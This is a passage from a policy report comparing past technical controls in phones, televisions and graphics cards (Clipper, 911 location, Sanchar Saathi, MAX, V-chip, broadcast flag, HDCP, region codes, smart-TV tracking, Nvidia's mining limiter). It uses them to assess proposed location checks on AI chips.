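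The uneven fall in thefts across London suggests that policing caused much of it. The Met concentrated its officers, drones and fast electric bikes on places such as Westminster, where thefts fell by 45.8% in the first five months of 2026. Westminster accounted for 4,500 of the 6,700 fewer thefts across London in that period, while thefts elsewhere in the city fell by only about 10%. A stronger lock should protect an iPhone equally well anywhere in London, so it can't easily explain the gap. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reports that police credit a dedicated task force.

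The decline did not speed up after Apple's change, either. If the Met's June and October announcements count the same offences, thefts from January to May 2026 were about 21% lower than a year earlier, and thefts from June to August were about 16% lower. The change may still work, because thieves need time to learn that a phone has lost its value. If that takes six to nine months, as Price estimates, an effect might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

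Criminals have begun to adapt. The Met says they increasingly pose as trusted organisations, or use threats, to get passwords from the owners of stolen phones. A better lock doesn't prevent this, because the owner can still unlock the phone.

The Met welcomed Apple's changes but still wants legislation. It has asked the Home Office to prepare minimum technical standards that would make any phone stolen in the UK effectively unusable. In a poll of 1,109 adults that the Met published, 83% supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones. Rowley has also called for a law requiring all phone companies to publish data on stolen devices and how many reconnect, which would let outsiders check whether the locks work.

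## What happened when governments ordered tracing or access into phones?

The law that London's police want would follow earlier attempts by governments to decide what goes into phones. In the 1990s the US government promoted a chip that let it listen to encrypted calls, but almost nobody bought it. In the same decade it ordered mobile networks to locate emergency callers, and few people objected. In late 2025 India and Russia each ordered phone makers to preinstall a state-backed app. India dropped its order within a week, while Russia's app now has tens of millions of daily users.

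### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble ordinary telephone calls, and American officials feared that criminals would use such products to defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed. It encrypted calls strongly, but the state would hold a copy of each device's key, an arrangement called key escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy, describes Clipper as a first generation for telephones, with later chips meant to cover computers.

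Each chip had its own secret key, *K*. The government split it into two parts so that *K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂, where ⊕ means comparing the parts bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. One part alone revealed nothing about *K*. Attorney General Janet Reno named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury as the two holders, according to a timeline kept by EPIC, a privacy group.

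When a call began, the two phones agreed on a new key and used it to scramble the speech. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the call's key, which was locked with *K*. A "family key" common to all Clipper chips locked the whole block. Police tapping the line would open the block with the family key, read the serial number and take it to the two agencies with proof of their legal authority. Each agency would hand over its part of *K*, and the police could then rebuild *K*, recover the call's key and listen. A leak of the family key would have exposed only serial numbers, because *K* still protected the call's key.

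No statute required the scheme. The Commerce Department approved it in February 1994 as a standard for federal agencies, and private companies were free to ignore it. The government tried to create a market by buying Clipper phones itself and making them easy to export, while American law treated other strong encryption as a munition. The New York Times (1994) reported that industry executives suspected the scheme was a first step towards compulsion.

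In a poll of 1,000 Americans for Time (1994) and CNN, 80% opposed the Clipper chip once told about it (McCandlish 1994). That figure must depend partly on how the pollsters described the chip, but two-thirds also thought protecting the privacy of calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published details of a flaw that would let two people use Clipper for conversations the police could not unscramble. NIST (1994) replied that the design still worked as intended, combining secure calls with lawful wiretaps, and stressed that its use was "strictly voluntary".

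Clipper's voluntary status was a weakness. Blaze's retrospective, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, lists the objections raised when it was proposed, including the question of why criminals would choose a system that the government had announced it could decrypt. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an MIT course page, documents that EPIC obtained in August 1995 showed that the FBI had privately decided in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives. Throughout 1994, the administration assured people that it planned no such controls.

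The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper phones, but few others bought them. EFF later wrote that the Clipper proposal was dead by 1996. No court ruled on whether the scheme was lawful, since nobody had to use it.

### Locating emergency callers

When someone calls 911 from a landline, the dispatcher sees an address because the phone company knows where the line ends. Mobile phones have no fixed address, so in June 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio spectrum that mobile networks use, ordered the networks to supply a location. They first had to pass on the caller's number and the position of the tower handling the call. From October 2001 they were supposed to start supplying the caller's latitude and longitude.

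Networks could locate a phone in two ways. Several towers could time the arrival of its signal, or the phone could time signals from GPS satellites, with the network sending it a list of the satellites overhead to speed up the process. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so locating a phone to within 50 metres means measuring time to about a sixth of a microsecond.

The network sends the call, with a reference number, to the emergency centre that covers the tower. The centre's software looks up the number in a location database, which gets the coordinates from the network and sends them to the dispatcher's screen. A precise fix can take half a minute, so the dispatcher may see only the tower's position at first and have to request the location again. Since 2018, iPhones and Android phones have also been able to send a position they work out themselves from satellites and nearby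 Wi-Fi networks.

The FCC has tightened its accuracy targets over time:

| Rules of | Target |
|---|---|
| 1999, position found by the phone | Within 50 metres for 67% of calls and 150 metres for 95% |
| 1999, position found by the network | Within 100 metres for 67% of calls and 300 metres for 95% |
| 2015 | Within 50 metres, or a usable street address, for 80% of calls by 2021 |
| 2019 | Height to within 3 metres, about one storey, for 80% of indoor test calls |

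Networks repeatedly missed their deadlines. The FCC granted extensions, and in 2007 it fined three companies about $2.8 million in total because too few of their customers had phones that could report a location. But the networks objected mainly to the cost and timing. Before the order, they had accepted the principle of locating emergency callers in an agreement with organisations that represent emergency dispatchers, and callers had an obvious reason to want to be located. The rule also covered only calls to 911, so a phone's owner started the process by calling.

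In the Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999, Congress barred networks from using or disclosing a customer's call location without "express prior authorization", except in emergencies. Providing location data to police met much more resistance. Privacy groups and the phone industry sued over a separate FCC rule requiring networks to be able to tell police which tower a suspect's phone was using, but they lost on that point in 2000.

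Despite the limit on disclosure, the big networks for years sold access to customers' locations through intermediaries, which were supposed to obtain consent. A Missouri sheriff used one such service to look up phones, including a judge's, without a warrant. In January 2019 a reporter for the news site Motherboard paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone. The next month the site reported that some of the data on sale was the precise, satellite-assisted kind intended for 911. In 2024 the FCC fined the networks nearly $200 million. Appeals courts disagreed the following year about whether it could impose such fines without a jury trial.

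Networks have to know roughly where every phone is to connect calls, so much of this trade would have been possible without the 911 rule. But they built the means to collect satellite-assisted location data largely to satisfy the FCC. A location check on AI chips would carry the same risk if its records were useful not only to export-control officials but also to others, such as a data centre's competitors.

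The comparison fails in one important respect because people who dial 911 want to be found. The FCC could rely on positions that phones calculate for themselves. A smuggler would have every reason to make a chip report a false position, so the proposals for chips instead measure how long the chip takes to return a signed reply.

### India's Sanchar Saathi order

India's Department of Telecommunications already offered an app, Sanchar Saathi, that checks a phone's IMEI against the blocklist and lets people report stolen phones and suspected fraud. On 28 November 2025 the department directed all manufacturers and importers to preinstall the app on phones for use in India. The app had to be visible when the owner first set up the phone, and makers could not disable or restrict its functions, according to *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), a press release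 from India's Ministry of Communications. Companies had 90 days to comply and 120 to report back. For phones already in shops and warehouses, they were to "make an endeavour" to add the app through a software update.

The ministry relied on the Telecom Cyber Security Rules of 2024, which let the government direct makers of equipment with an IMEI to help with tampered devices. It cited copied IMEIs and India's large second-hand market, where honest buyers end up with stolen phones. Both problems are real, but a power to demand help with tampered phones is a weak basis for putting an app on every new phone.

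Indian officials privately ordered that new smartphones come with a state cybersecurity app. A news report made the order public on Monday 1 December 2025, and by Wednesday the government had withdrawn it. Reuters' *India revokes order to preload cybersecurity app on smartphones after outcry* (2025) described objections from opposition politicians, newspaper editorials and privacy groups. Randeep Singh Surjewala of the Congress party demanded to know the legal authority for a "non-removable app" and warned that it could contain a backdoor. His colleague K.C. Venugopal called the order "beyond unconstitutional", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Scraps Order Mandating State Cybersecurity App on New Smartphones*, and the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said that the app did not enable snooping. Apple and Samsung had no plans to comply, and Apple has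 a general policy against preinstalling other organisations' apps that users can't delete.

The government gave a different reason for its retreat. India's Ministry of Communications said in *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) that compulsion was no longer needed because 14 million people had downloaded the app and 600,000 had registered for it in a single day, ten times the usual number. Sensor Tower, which tracks app downloads, had found that daily downloads rose only 13% on the Monday, to 78,000. The two figures may cover different days and count different things. Even so, 14 million is a small share of India's phone users, and downloads by other people would hardly remove the need for a mandate meant to reach "less aware citizens". The outcry and the makers' refusal explain the timing much better.

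The ministry also said users could remove the app whenever they wanted. This seems to conflict with the original wording, which phone makers had understood to mean that the app must stay on the phone. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, welcomed the withdrawal but said it was waiting for a formal legal order.

The dispute over phones continued into 2026. Officials were already considering a proposal from mobile networks to require phone makers to keep satellite-assisted location always on, so that investigators could get precise positions. Apple, Google and Samsung opposed it. In January 2026 phone makers also objected to draft security standards that they said would have required them to show the government their source code. The IT ministry denied seeking the code and said it was still consulting the industry.

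### Russia's MAX messenger

In December 2019, before the MAX messenger existed, Russia passed a law that lets the government list domestic software that sellers must put on new devices. The law has applied to phones, tablets and computers since 2021. On 21 August 2025 the government announced that MAX, made by the state-controlled company VK, would join the list from 1 September. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kremlin-endorsed social app to come preinstalled on all Russian smartphones* (2025).

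MAX replaced VK Messenger, which had been on the preinstallation list since 2023 (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max to Come Pre-Installed on Devices Starting Next Month*, 2025). VK Messenger's reach is a useful test of what preinstallation does by itself. After more than two years on the list, it reached 17.9 million people in July 2025, compared with 97.3 million for WhatsApp and 90.8 million for Telegram (Arab News, *Russia orders state-backed MAX messenger app, a WhatsApp rival, pre-installed on phones*, 2025).

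Russian authorities restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and moved against Telegram that spring. They also tied MAX, a state-backed messaging app, to public services. One woman told Reuters (*Kremlin's drive for a state-backed messaging app touches a nerve for some*, 2026) that she had to install MAX because the state services portal would send a confirmation code only there. Posle's *MAX by Mandate* describes pressure on state employees and students to install the app. Schools and agencies in Crimea reportedly asked staff to confirm in writing that they had done so.

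MAX's audience has grown quickly. An undated Levada Center poll, apparently from the early months, found that about 6% of Russians used it. VK counted an average of 45 million daily users in December 2025 (VK, *MAX now has 75 mn registered users*, 2025) and 90 million by October 2026 (Kommersant, *Max в третьем квартале заработал 700 млн рублей*, 2026). VK benefits from large numbers, but it bases the latest one on data from Mediascope, an audience-measurement firm. Most Russians do not buy a phone in any given year, so preinstallation on new devices cannot account for growth on this scale. Most of it must have come from blocking the alternatives and requiring MAX for services.

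Many people use MAX without giving up the apps it was meant to replace. MAX reached 86.2 million people in June 2026, while Telegram reached 75.7 million and WhatsApp 63.5 million, according to Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site. Although Telegram and WhatsApp were almost completely blocked, Telegram had lost only about a sixth of its audience since July 2025 and WhatsApp about a third. Smaller foreign messengers that remained legal also gained users. The Turkish app BiP more than doubled its Russian audience in three months, to 4.3 million.

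A count of MAX users would include people who keep the app off their main phones. Pertsev's *A gut punch in the middle of campaign season* (2025) reported that many officials had installed it only on old devices, and DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) reported that some users were buying separate phones for it.

Critics call MAX a surveillance tool, while state media say it asks for less access to users' data than WhatsApp or Telegram does. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026), the most detailed technical account, found that VK's servers can read every message and that VK can switch on functions for a single account without an update or any visible sign. InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the state had used these abilities against a particular person. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks some fears are overblown,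 since the state can already locate people through phone towers.

Firmware updates could also change an AI chip's features after sale, so a buyer could test its location check thoroughly and still not know what a later update would add. Inspecting a few chips would therefore not fully settle a suspicion like the one China raised about Nvidia's H20.

### Why the outcomes differed

The accepted feature was not the only one useful to phone owners. Sanchar Saathi helps people block a stolen phone, and 14 million Indians had chosen to install it. But the order would have put a state app on everyone's phone, with vague limits on what it might do later. The American rule on emergency calls had a narrow purpose that callers shared, and the industry had agreed to it beforehand. Congress also restricted other uses of the location data by law before most phones could report a precise position.

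Russia removed the alternatives without winning that kind of acceptance. It could do so because the government controls the networks and faces little effective opposition in parliament or the courts. The FBI had privately thought Clipper would also need the alternatives removed, and it later pushed for a law against them, but Congress never passed one. India's government faced a free press, an opposition and two manufacturers that were prepared to refuse.

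The US government's position on AI chips combines elements of these cases. It can refuse an export licence for any chip without a location check, so a foreign buyer who wants Nvidia's best products has little choice. But it cannot stop that buyer from turning to a Chinese supplier, just as it could not make people buy Clipper phones. How much that matters depends on how far Chinese chips lag behind. A location check would not directly benefit an honest owner, except perhaps by speeding up the licence, so its purpose would have to be one that buyers at least tolerate. The clearest way to copy the emergency-call rule would be to pass a law, before the checks are installed, limiting who may see the location data and for what purpose.

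## What became of the controls built into televisions?

Televisions show how similar controls fared under different kinds of authority. Congress required the V-chip, which reached nearly every American set, but few parents used it. A court struck down the broadcast flag, a regulator's rule against redistributing programmes, before it took effect. Private licences imposed encryption between players and screens, which remained in use after its master key leaked. They also imposed region codes on discs, which failed because shopkeepers got around them. Manufacturers meanwhile added a tracing feature that records what people watch, and American authorities have been trying to restrict it since 2017.

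### The V-chip

Since January 2000, all new American televisions have had to include a V-chip, which reads a rating code that broadcasters and cable channels send with each programme (Congressional Research Service, 2007). A parent sets a password and uses the remote control to choose which ratings to block. The television industry created the ratings, which combine an age band such as TV-14 with letters for particular content, such as D for suggestive dialogue.

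Parents could choose whether to use the V-chip. *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) reports a study of whether they would, which followed 150 Philadelphia-area families with children aged 7 to 10 for a year from November 1999. The researchers randomly assigned the families to three groups. They gave 58 families a new 27-inch set, explained the ratings and taught the mothers to program the V-chip. They gave another 52 the same set but pointed out the parental controls only as one feature among several. The other 40 received money and no set. The researchers hid the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it.

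After a year, nine of the 110 families given new sets had the V-chip switched on. Fourteen had got it working and then turned it off, ten had tried and failed, and 77 (70%) had never tried. This means 21% of the families ever had it working. Jordan and Woodard report that 30% programmed the chip, a figure that includes the ten who tried and failed. In the group not given sets, five families bought a television with a V-chip during the year. Only two of them realised it had one, and none used it.

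The design put some parents off. They had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if the parent was slow, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed the last step, so their settings did nothing and they didn't know it. Over a third of families said their set could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. Other parents didn't want the feature. Of the families who never tried it, about a third said they didn't need it and another 23% trusted their children to choose.

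Teaching may have helped a little. In the group that got the lesson, 36% of families (21 of 58) tried the chip, against 23% (12 of 52) of those who got only the set. Jordan and Woodard call the difference significant, but in a simple comparison of two groups that size, a gap as large would appear by chance about one time in seven if the lesson had no effect.

The researchers then visited 28 families at home, programmed the chip as the parents wished and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and 16 said they were very likely to keep using it, though these families had agreed to take part and were probably keener than most. But the chip changed little about what their children watched. Most parents blocked only programmes rated TV-14 or TV-MA (for mature audiences), which left the children's favourites unblocked. The average family had four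 televisions, so a determined child could watch in another room, and the chip did not block the advertisements, trailers and news that worried some mothers.

National figures were no better. Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found that 40% of American parents had a television with a V-chip, but only 7% had ever used the chip. Of the parents who had one, 53% didn't know it, 30% chose not to use it and 17% had used it to block something. Many homes still had older sets because the requirement was only 18 months old, but even if every parent had owned a V-chip and used it at the same rate, only 17% would have used it. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that 40% of parents thought the ratings were inaccurate.

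In the Kaiser Family Foundation's 2007 survey of 1,008 parents, *Parents, Children & Media*, parents said they were gaining control over their children's exposure to sex and violence. The V-chip is only one possible reason. It reads only the rating code in a broadcast or cable signal, so it has no effect on programmes that arrive through a streaming app.

A requirement to put a security mechanism in every AI chip could end the same way unless someone also has a duty to run the checks.

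### The broadcast flag

The V-chip requirement was based on a statute, but the FCC had no statutory authority for the broadcast flag, a rule that existed for 18 months and never took effect.

In the early 2000s American stations were changing from analogue to digital transmission. Film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would spread digital copies of programmes over the internet, and argued that the most valuable programmes would move to pay television unless the FCC prevented such sharing. The FCC asked for comments in August 2002 and received thousands, many of them hostile. In November 2003 it nevertheless adopted the broadcast flag, a digital code inside the broadcast signal. Any device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including a suitably equipped computer, would have had to recognise the code and limit redistribution of the programme.

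The flag worked much like the banknote watermark, which copier makers had agreed to look for, but many electronics companies had not agreed to the flag. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, a summary of the challengers' case, EFF complained that copyright holders led by the film industry had drafted the rule.

The Commission conceded that mass redistribution was forthcoming but not imminent, and that it might never before have used its powers over equipment makers in this way. Commissioner Abernathy voted for the rule but wrote that the question might be one for Congress, and hoped that a court would decide it before July 2005. Two colleagues dissented in part because broadcasters could flag material already out of copyright.

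Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule in court. They first had to show that it would probably harm at least one of their members, and a librarian at North Carolina State University gave an example. Her library was helping a Spanish teacher put short clips of a Univision programme on a password-protected site for distance students. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it. Photoshop had similarly blocked the designer who had the Bank of England's permission to use its notes.

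A federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, decided the case on whether the FCC had authority to make the rule. The Commission had cited no specific statute and relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, a general power to make rules in support of its duties. It could use that power only if the subject fell within its general authority over communication by wire and radio, and the rule was reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress had given it.

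The judges held that the flag failed the first condition. The FCC could regulate a television while it was receiving a broadcast, but the flag took effect only after the broadcast was over. The judges therefore did not need to consider the challengers' other arguments, that the rule conflicted with copyright law and that the Commission had reasoned badly.

TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reported a warning from the head of the broadcasters' association that viewers might lose the best programmes on local television. Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* noted that Congress would now have to act, because broadcasters could not scramble their signals instead. The digital sets already in people's homes could not have unscrambled them. Congress never passed a flag law, and the big networks went on broadcasting without one. A good deal of expensive drama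 later moved to cable and streaming, but there were many reasons for that.

BIS has clearer legal authority than the FCC had, because a statute explicitly gives it powers over exports and resales. Requiring a chip to keep reporting its position while it is in the data centre that BIS approved would extend beyond regulating exports and resales, because nobody is transferring the chip at that point. Making the reporting a condition of an export licence, which the seller accepts in return for permission to sell, would probably be easier to defend legally. The Chip Security Act would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority.

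### Encryption between player and screen

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to encrypt video on its way from a source, such as a Blu-ray player, to a screen. Each approved device has keys embedded in its chips, and the player uses them to check that the screen has a licence before sending it the picture. Manufacturers take out licences "under strict conditions", according to Softpedia's *Intel Not Very Concerned About HDCP Copy Protection Crack*. No law or regulator required HDCP, but a manufacturer that refused a licence would be selling screens that could not show protected films from any player.

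The HDCP system depended on a master key staying secret. Cryptographers found weaknesses in the first version of HDCP in 2001. On 13 September 2010 an anonymous user published the master key online, and within days Intel confirmed that it was genuine, as Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported.

HDCP stayed in use after its master key leaked. Intel said, according to TechSpot's *Intel*, that several hundred licensees and a large installed base of devices would continue to use it, and that the company could sue anyone who sold equipment exploiting the leak. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, relayed the argument that Hollywood had more to fear from black-market manufacturers than from ordinary viewers. Anyone could run the program that broke DVD encryption, but misusing the HDCP key was expected to require special hardware. HDCP probably also survived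 because people who copy films illegally need only one good copy, and they had other sources. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much copying followed the leak.

The lasting remedy was a new version with stronger encryption, which reached homes slowly. Two years after the leak, Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) described the old version as the one readers probably had in their televisions. Later, 4K films generally required the new version. Some of the first 4K sets lacked it, so their owners, who had no part in the leak, could not play those films from a protected source.

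HDCP survived the leak of its keys mainly because players and screens have to work together. A screen maker that dropped it would have sold screens that didn't work with other companies' players. A location check on AI chips would have no similar support if its keys leaked, because a diverted chip only has to work with the other chips in the same data centre.

### Region codes on discs

Region codes were the television control closest in aim to an export control, because they limited where people could use a product they had bought. When DVDs arrived in the late 1990s, the film studios divided the world into six regions. The United States and Canada were region 1, Japan and most of Europe region 2, Australia and Latin America region 4, and mainland China region 6. Each player had a region number and would not play a disc unless that number was on the disc's list of permitted regions. The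 licence for the DVD's copy protection required player makers to build this in.

Film studios used region codes so that they could sell a film on disc in America while cinemas elsewhere were still showing it, and charge different prices in different countries. Viewers gained nothing from the codes, and within a few years shops in Britain and Australia were openly selling "multi-region" players that ignored them. Manufacturers had little reason to object, since a player that accepted every disc was easier to sell and the studios' regional prices brought them no income. The studios added a second check to some American discs from 2000, but shops kept selling multi-region players.

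Competition regulators sided more with the shops than with the studios. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission began looking into region codes in 2000 and argued that they denied Australians cheaper and more varied discs from abroad. In 2001 Mario Monti, the EU's competition commissioner, said he was examining whether the codes kept European prices high, though the European Commission never prohibited them. Australia strengthened its ban on bypassing copyright protections in a law that took effect in 2007, but exempted region checks on films and computer games. New Zealand made a similar exception in 2008. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format released in 2016, has no region codes.

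Export controls have much stronger backing, because smuggling AI chips is a crime and smugglers can go to prison. But American law won't determine how other governments see a location check. Australia saw region codes as somebody else's restriction on goods its residents had paid for. A government that sees a location check the same way might decline to protect it or even allow people to remove it.

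### Televisions that recognise what people watch

Most smart televisions can identify what is on the screen, a function the industry calls automatic content recognition. The set sends short samples of the picture or sound, or a digital fingerprint made from them, to a company that compares them with a library of known programmes. The match shows what the household is watching and when. Manufacturers use the results to recommend programmes, measure audiences and sell advertising. No government asked for this tracing feature, and the company that installs it benefits most.

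In 2013 a British blogger found that his LG television kept sending data to the company after he had switched off the collection of viewing information, according to InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the main cases. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey's attorney general brought a case against Vizio, which had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million sets and sold it. The collection was on by default, and Vizio had added it to older sets through remote updates. Some customers' only notice was a pop-up that vanished after a minute and mentioned "program offers and suggestions" but not the sale of data, according to Captain Compliance's *Privacy Alert*, a vendor's blog. Vizio paid $2.2 million, or 20 cents a set, and had to get clear consent from then on.

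*Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi et al., 2024) reports an audit of the traffic from Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. Recognition kept running even when people used the television only as a screen for another device. UC Davis' *Your Smart TV is Watching What You Watch* gives the example of a television used as a computer monitor. Opting out stopped the traffic to the recognition servers.

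*Watching the Watchers*, a larger American study from 2026, was less reassuring. Researchers at Northeastern University tested 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, covering eight operating systems that run about 95% of American smart sets. They tested each set with ten ways of watching, from an aerial to a games console, both with recognition switched on and after opting out. They ran 5,943 experiments, an average of about 25 for each combination. They used controlled programmes to identify the servers that responded to what was on screen, and then compared the traffic.

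*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, summarised test results that The Verge reported on 4 November 2026. Every set that showed recognition traffic scanned broadcasts from an aerial, and scanning also covered HDMI inputs, where people plug in consoles and cable boxes. The Netflix and YouTube apps showed almost no recognition traffic. Opting out stopped most sets from contacting the suspected servers, but the Samsung and Roku sets did not stop entirely, and opting out made no difference on the Vizio set.

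These results do not prove that the three companies ignored their customers' choice, because almost all the traffic was encrypted and the researchers could not tell what it contained. Vizio says it was routine operational data, such as diagnostics. Samsung says its sets stop collecting new viewing data as soon as the owner opts out. In 2024 Anselmi had found that Samsung's traffic did stop, but on a different model. Roku is more open about the limits, stating in its policy that turning the feature off does not affect data on what people stream over the internet.

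The Verge also asked 11 makers of televisions and streaming devices 17 yes-or-no questions, and seven answered. Samsung, LG and Amazon said recognition was off by default, and Roku said the same of its American sets. Samsung denied capturing screenshots or video recordings, yet its Hong Kong policy page says the set "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information". Both statements can be true only if "snippets" means fingerprints or similarly reduced data.

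The study also found a security flaw that no privacy setting addressed. Vidaa, an operating system on Hisense, Toshiba and other sets, exposed recognition results from other people's televisions, along with a permanent identifier for each set. The researchers collected data from more than a million sets in three hours. Vidaa confirmed the flaw and added a login requirement, but the messages were still unencrypted on the day of the report.

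Texas has pushed hardest against the practice. On 15 December 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued five manufacturers for recording what Texans watched without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). The cases went in different directions:

| Manufacturer | Early rulings | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Court ordered it to stop collecting on 5 January 2026 and withdrew the order a day later | Agreement, 26 February 2026 |
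| LG | Judge refused an order on 19 December 2025, and Texas dropped its claims four days later | Agreed judgment, 11 May 2026 |
| Hisense | Temporary order to stop collecting, December 2025 | Pending |
| Sony | None reported | Pending |
| TCL | None reported | Pending |

Texas settled with Samsung and LG without a trial, after failing to get or keep an order against either company. Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025) had treated LG's case as over, but by May the company had agreed to ask for consent. Bloomberg Law reported that Samsung must show Texans clear consent screens and get their express consent before it collects viewing data. LG must also provide a simple way to opt out. Neither announcement extended these terms to people in other states. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) called this data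 collection "one of the lesser-known privacy issues in modern households", and that lack of awareness may be why buyers had put so little pressure on the makers.

Private plaintiffs have had less success. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reported that a federal judge in California threw out most of a proposed class action against Sony, including more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims, but let two common-law claims proceed. Five Samsung owners filed a similar suit in 2026. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reported in November 2026 that the Portuguese consumer group Citizens Voice had asked the courts to examine LG's sets and wanted some televisions taken off sale. LG denies the allegations.

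The owner of a Vizio television can see that the set is sending data but not what the data contains, and the owner of an AI chip might face the same uncertainty. A location check can avoid this, because the chip's signature proves which chip replied without hiding the contents of the reply. The owner could in principle read everything that leaves the building. Monitoring software that also reports on a fleet's health and workload would be harder to check, particularly if its maker encrypts the reports.

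### Samsung's blocking of looted sets

Samsung's televisions also have a remote lock. In July 2021 looters stole televisions from Samsung's distribution centre in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, during riots that followed the jailing of the former president Jacob Zuma. The next month Samsung announced that it was disabling the stolen sets with a function called TV Block, which it said was already in all its televisions.

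To apply the lock, Samsung entered the serial numbers of the missing sets on its servers. When one of these sets connects to the internet, the server recognises its number and disables all the set's functions. If Samsung blocked a television by mistake, the owner could have it restored by sending in proof of purchase and a valid television licence.

TV Block resembles a phone blocklist run by the manufacturer instead of the networks, and it works only on sets that go online. Samsung announced it after the July looting, so it could not have deterred the looters, though it may have discouraged people from buying the stolen sets. The company does not seem to have said how many sets it blocked or recovered, and there is no public evidence on whether later thefts fell. Technology news sites concluded from the announcement that Samsung could switch off its customers' televisions anywhere in the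 world.

Samsung knew which serial numbers to block because the sets were taken from its own warehouse, and no honest customer had yet bought them. Chipmakers would rarely have this advantage, because a buyer who sends an AI chip on to China has no reason to report it missing.

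## What predicts whether a control is circumvented?

In 2021 Nvidia, whose chips are the main target of the proposed controls, deliberately slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming graphics cards. Within 15 months other companies had restored almost all of the lost speed.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running huge numbers of repetitive calculations that secure a currency's transactions. In 2021 many mined Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, mostly on graphics cards. Bitpro Consulting estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on cards in 18 months and took perhaps 10% of the supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. Gamers struggled to find cards at the normal price. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* reported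 that a card with a suggested price of $699 sold for up to $2,400.

Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. Miners could buy a separate line of Nvidia cards that had no display outputs and so were useless to gamers.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 with a limit on cryptocurrency mining. By 16 March Nvidia had lifted the limit by mistake. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that Nvidia had released a test version of its driver, the software that runs the card, without the complete limiter. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The cards accepted it because it was genuine Nvidia software, and it had no expiry date. The driver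 was for Windows and most industrial miners used Linux, which reduced the damage.

Nvidia then updated the limiter and extended it to every card in the series except the RTX 3090 (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). In August 2021 a new version of a mining program raised the limited cards from 50% to about 70% of full mining speed (TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021)). On 7 May 2022 the mining-software company NiceHash announced that it could unlock some cards completely (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022)). Tom's Hardware tested the claim on one model, whose mining speed rose from 77 million to about 109 million calculations a second (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). NiceHash later restored two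 newer models, which had a later version of the limiter, to 90% (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

The reward for defeating the limiter was small per card but large in total. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter made a profit of about $5 a day. By halving the card's speed, the limiter cost a miner at least $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year, on a card with a list price of $329. By May 2022 profits had fallen, and even a much more expensive card earned only about $3.50 a day. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

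The limiter therefore slowed Ethereum mining by a third to a half on most new cards for about a year, and the complete unlock came only four months before the limiter stopped mattering. It is less clear whether gamers benefited. The Economist found that second-hand card prices moved almost in step with Ethereum's price, and *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* (Gordon, 2022) cites an index of card prices that fell 40% between December and April, before NiceHash's announcement.

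### Testing five predictors

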